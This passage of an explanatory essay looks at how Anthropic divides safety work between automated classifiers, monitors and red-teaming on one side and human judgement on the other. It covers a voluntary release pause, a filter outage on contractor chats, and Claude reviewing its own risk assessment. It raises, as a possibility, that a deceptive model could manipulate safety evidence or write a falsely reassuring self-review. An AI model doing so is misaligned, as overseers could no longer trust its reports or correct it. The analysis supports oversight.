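Judgement can also lead a company to stop when no rule requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also decide to end it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept that voluntary action isn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside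 AI companies, and speed limits on self-improving AI. Depending on their wording, such laws could give someone outside Anthropic the power to enforce a limit.

### What software does and what people judge

Anthropic automates much of the work of collecting evidence and blocking dangerous requests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of how staff and AI agents use its models, and classifiers that block dangerous activity. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of the risk it poses.

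| Task | What software does | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Classifiers block dangerous requests and answers | What to block, and how many harmless requests to refuse |
| Finding weaknesses in the classifiers | An automated system tries to get past them | Whether the remaining weaknesses are serious |
| Monitoring the use of models inside the company | Monitors search records for suspicious behaviour | What a warning means and whether to stop the work |
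| Measuring the acceleration of research | Benchmarks score each new model | Which baseline to use, how much is due to AI, and what to expect next |
| Accepting the overall risk | Claude comments on part of the assessment | Whether the benefits justify the risk |

The automated search for weaknesses has improved quickly. Anthropic used to rely heavily on rewarding outsiders who found ways past its classifiers. The company reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026, three months ahead of schedule, it met its goal of an internal method at least as good as all those participants combined.

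As AI does more of the research, it may also produce more of the evidence that people use to judge its safety. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers consider whether AI systems could have manipulated that evidence. Claude may find real mistakes when it reviews its own risk assessment, but a reassuring review would be poor evidence that Claude is safe, because a deceptive model could write one too.

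Even simple automated safeguards can fail unnoticed for a long time. The August report disclosed that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. People had already decided that these chats needed a filter, so Anthropic's choice of thresholds did not cause the failure. A fail-closed gate that blocked any answer without a classifier result would have exposed the gap on the first day.
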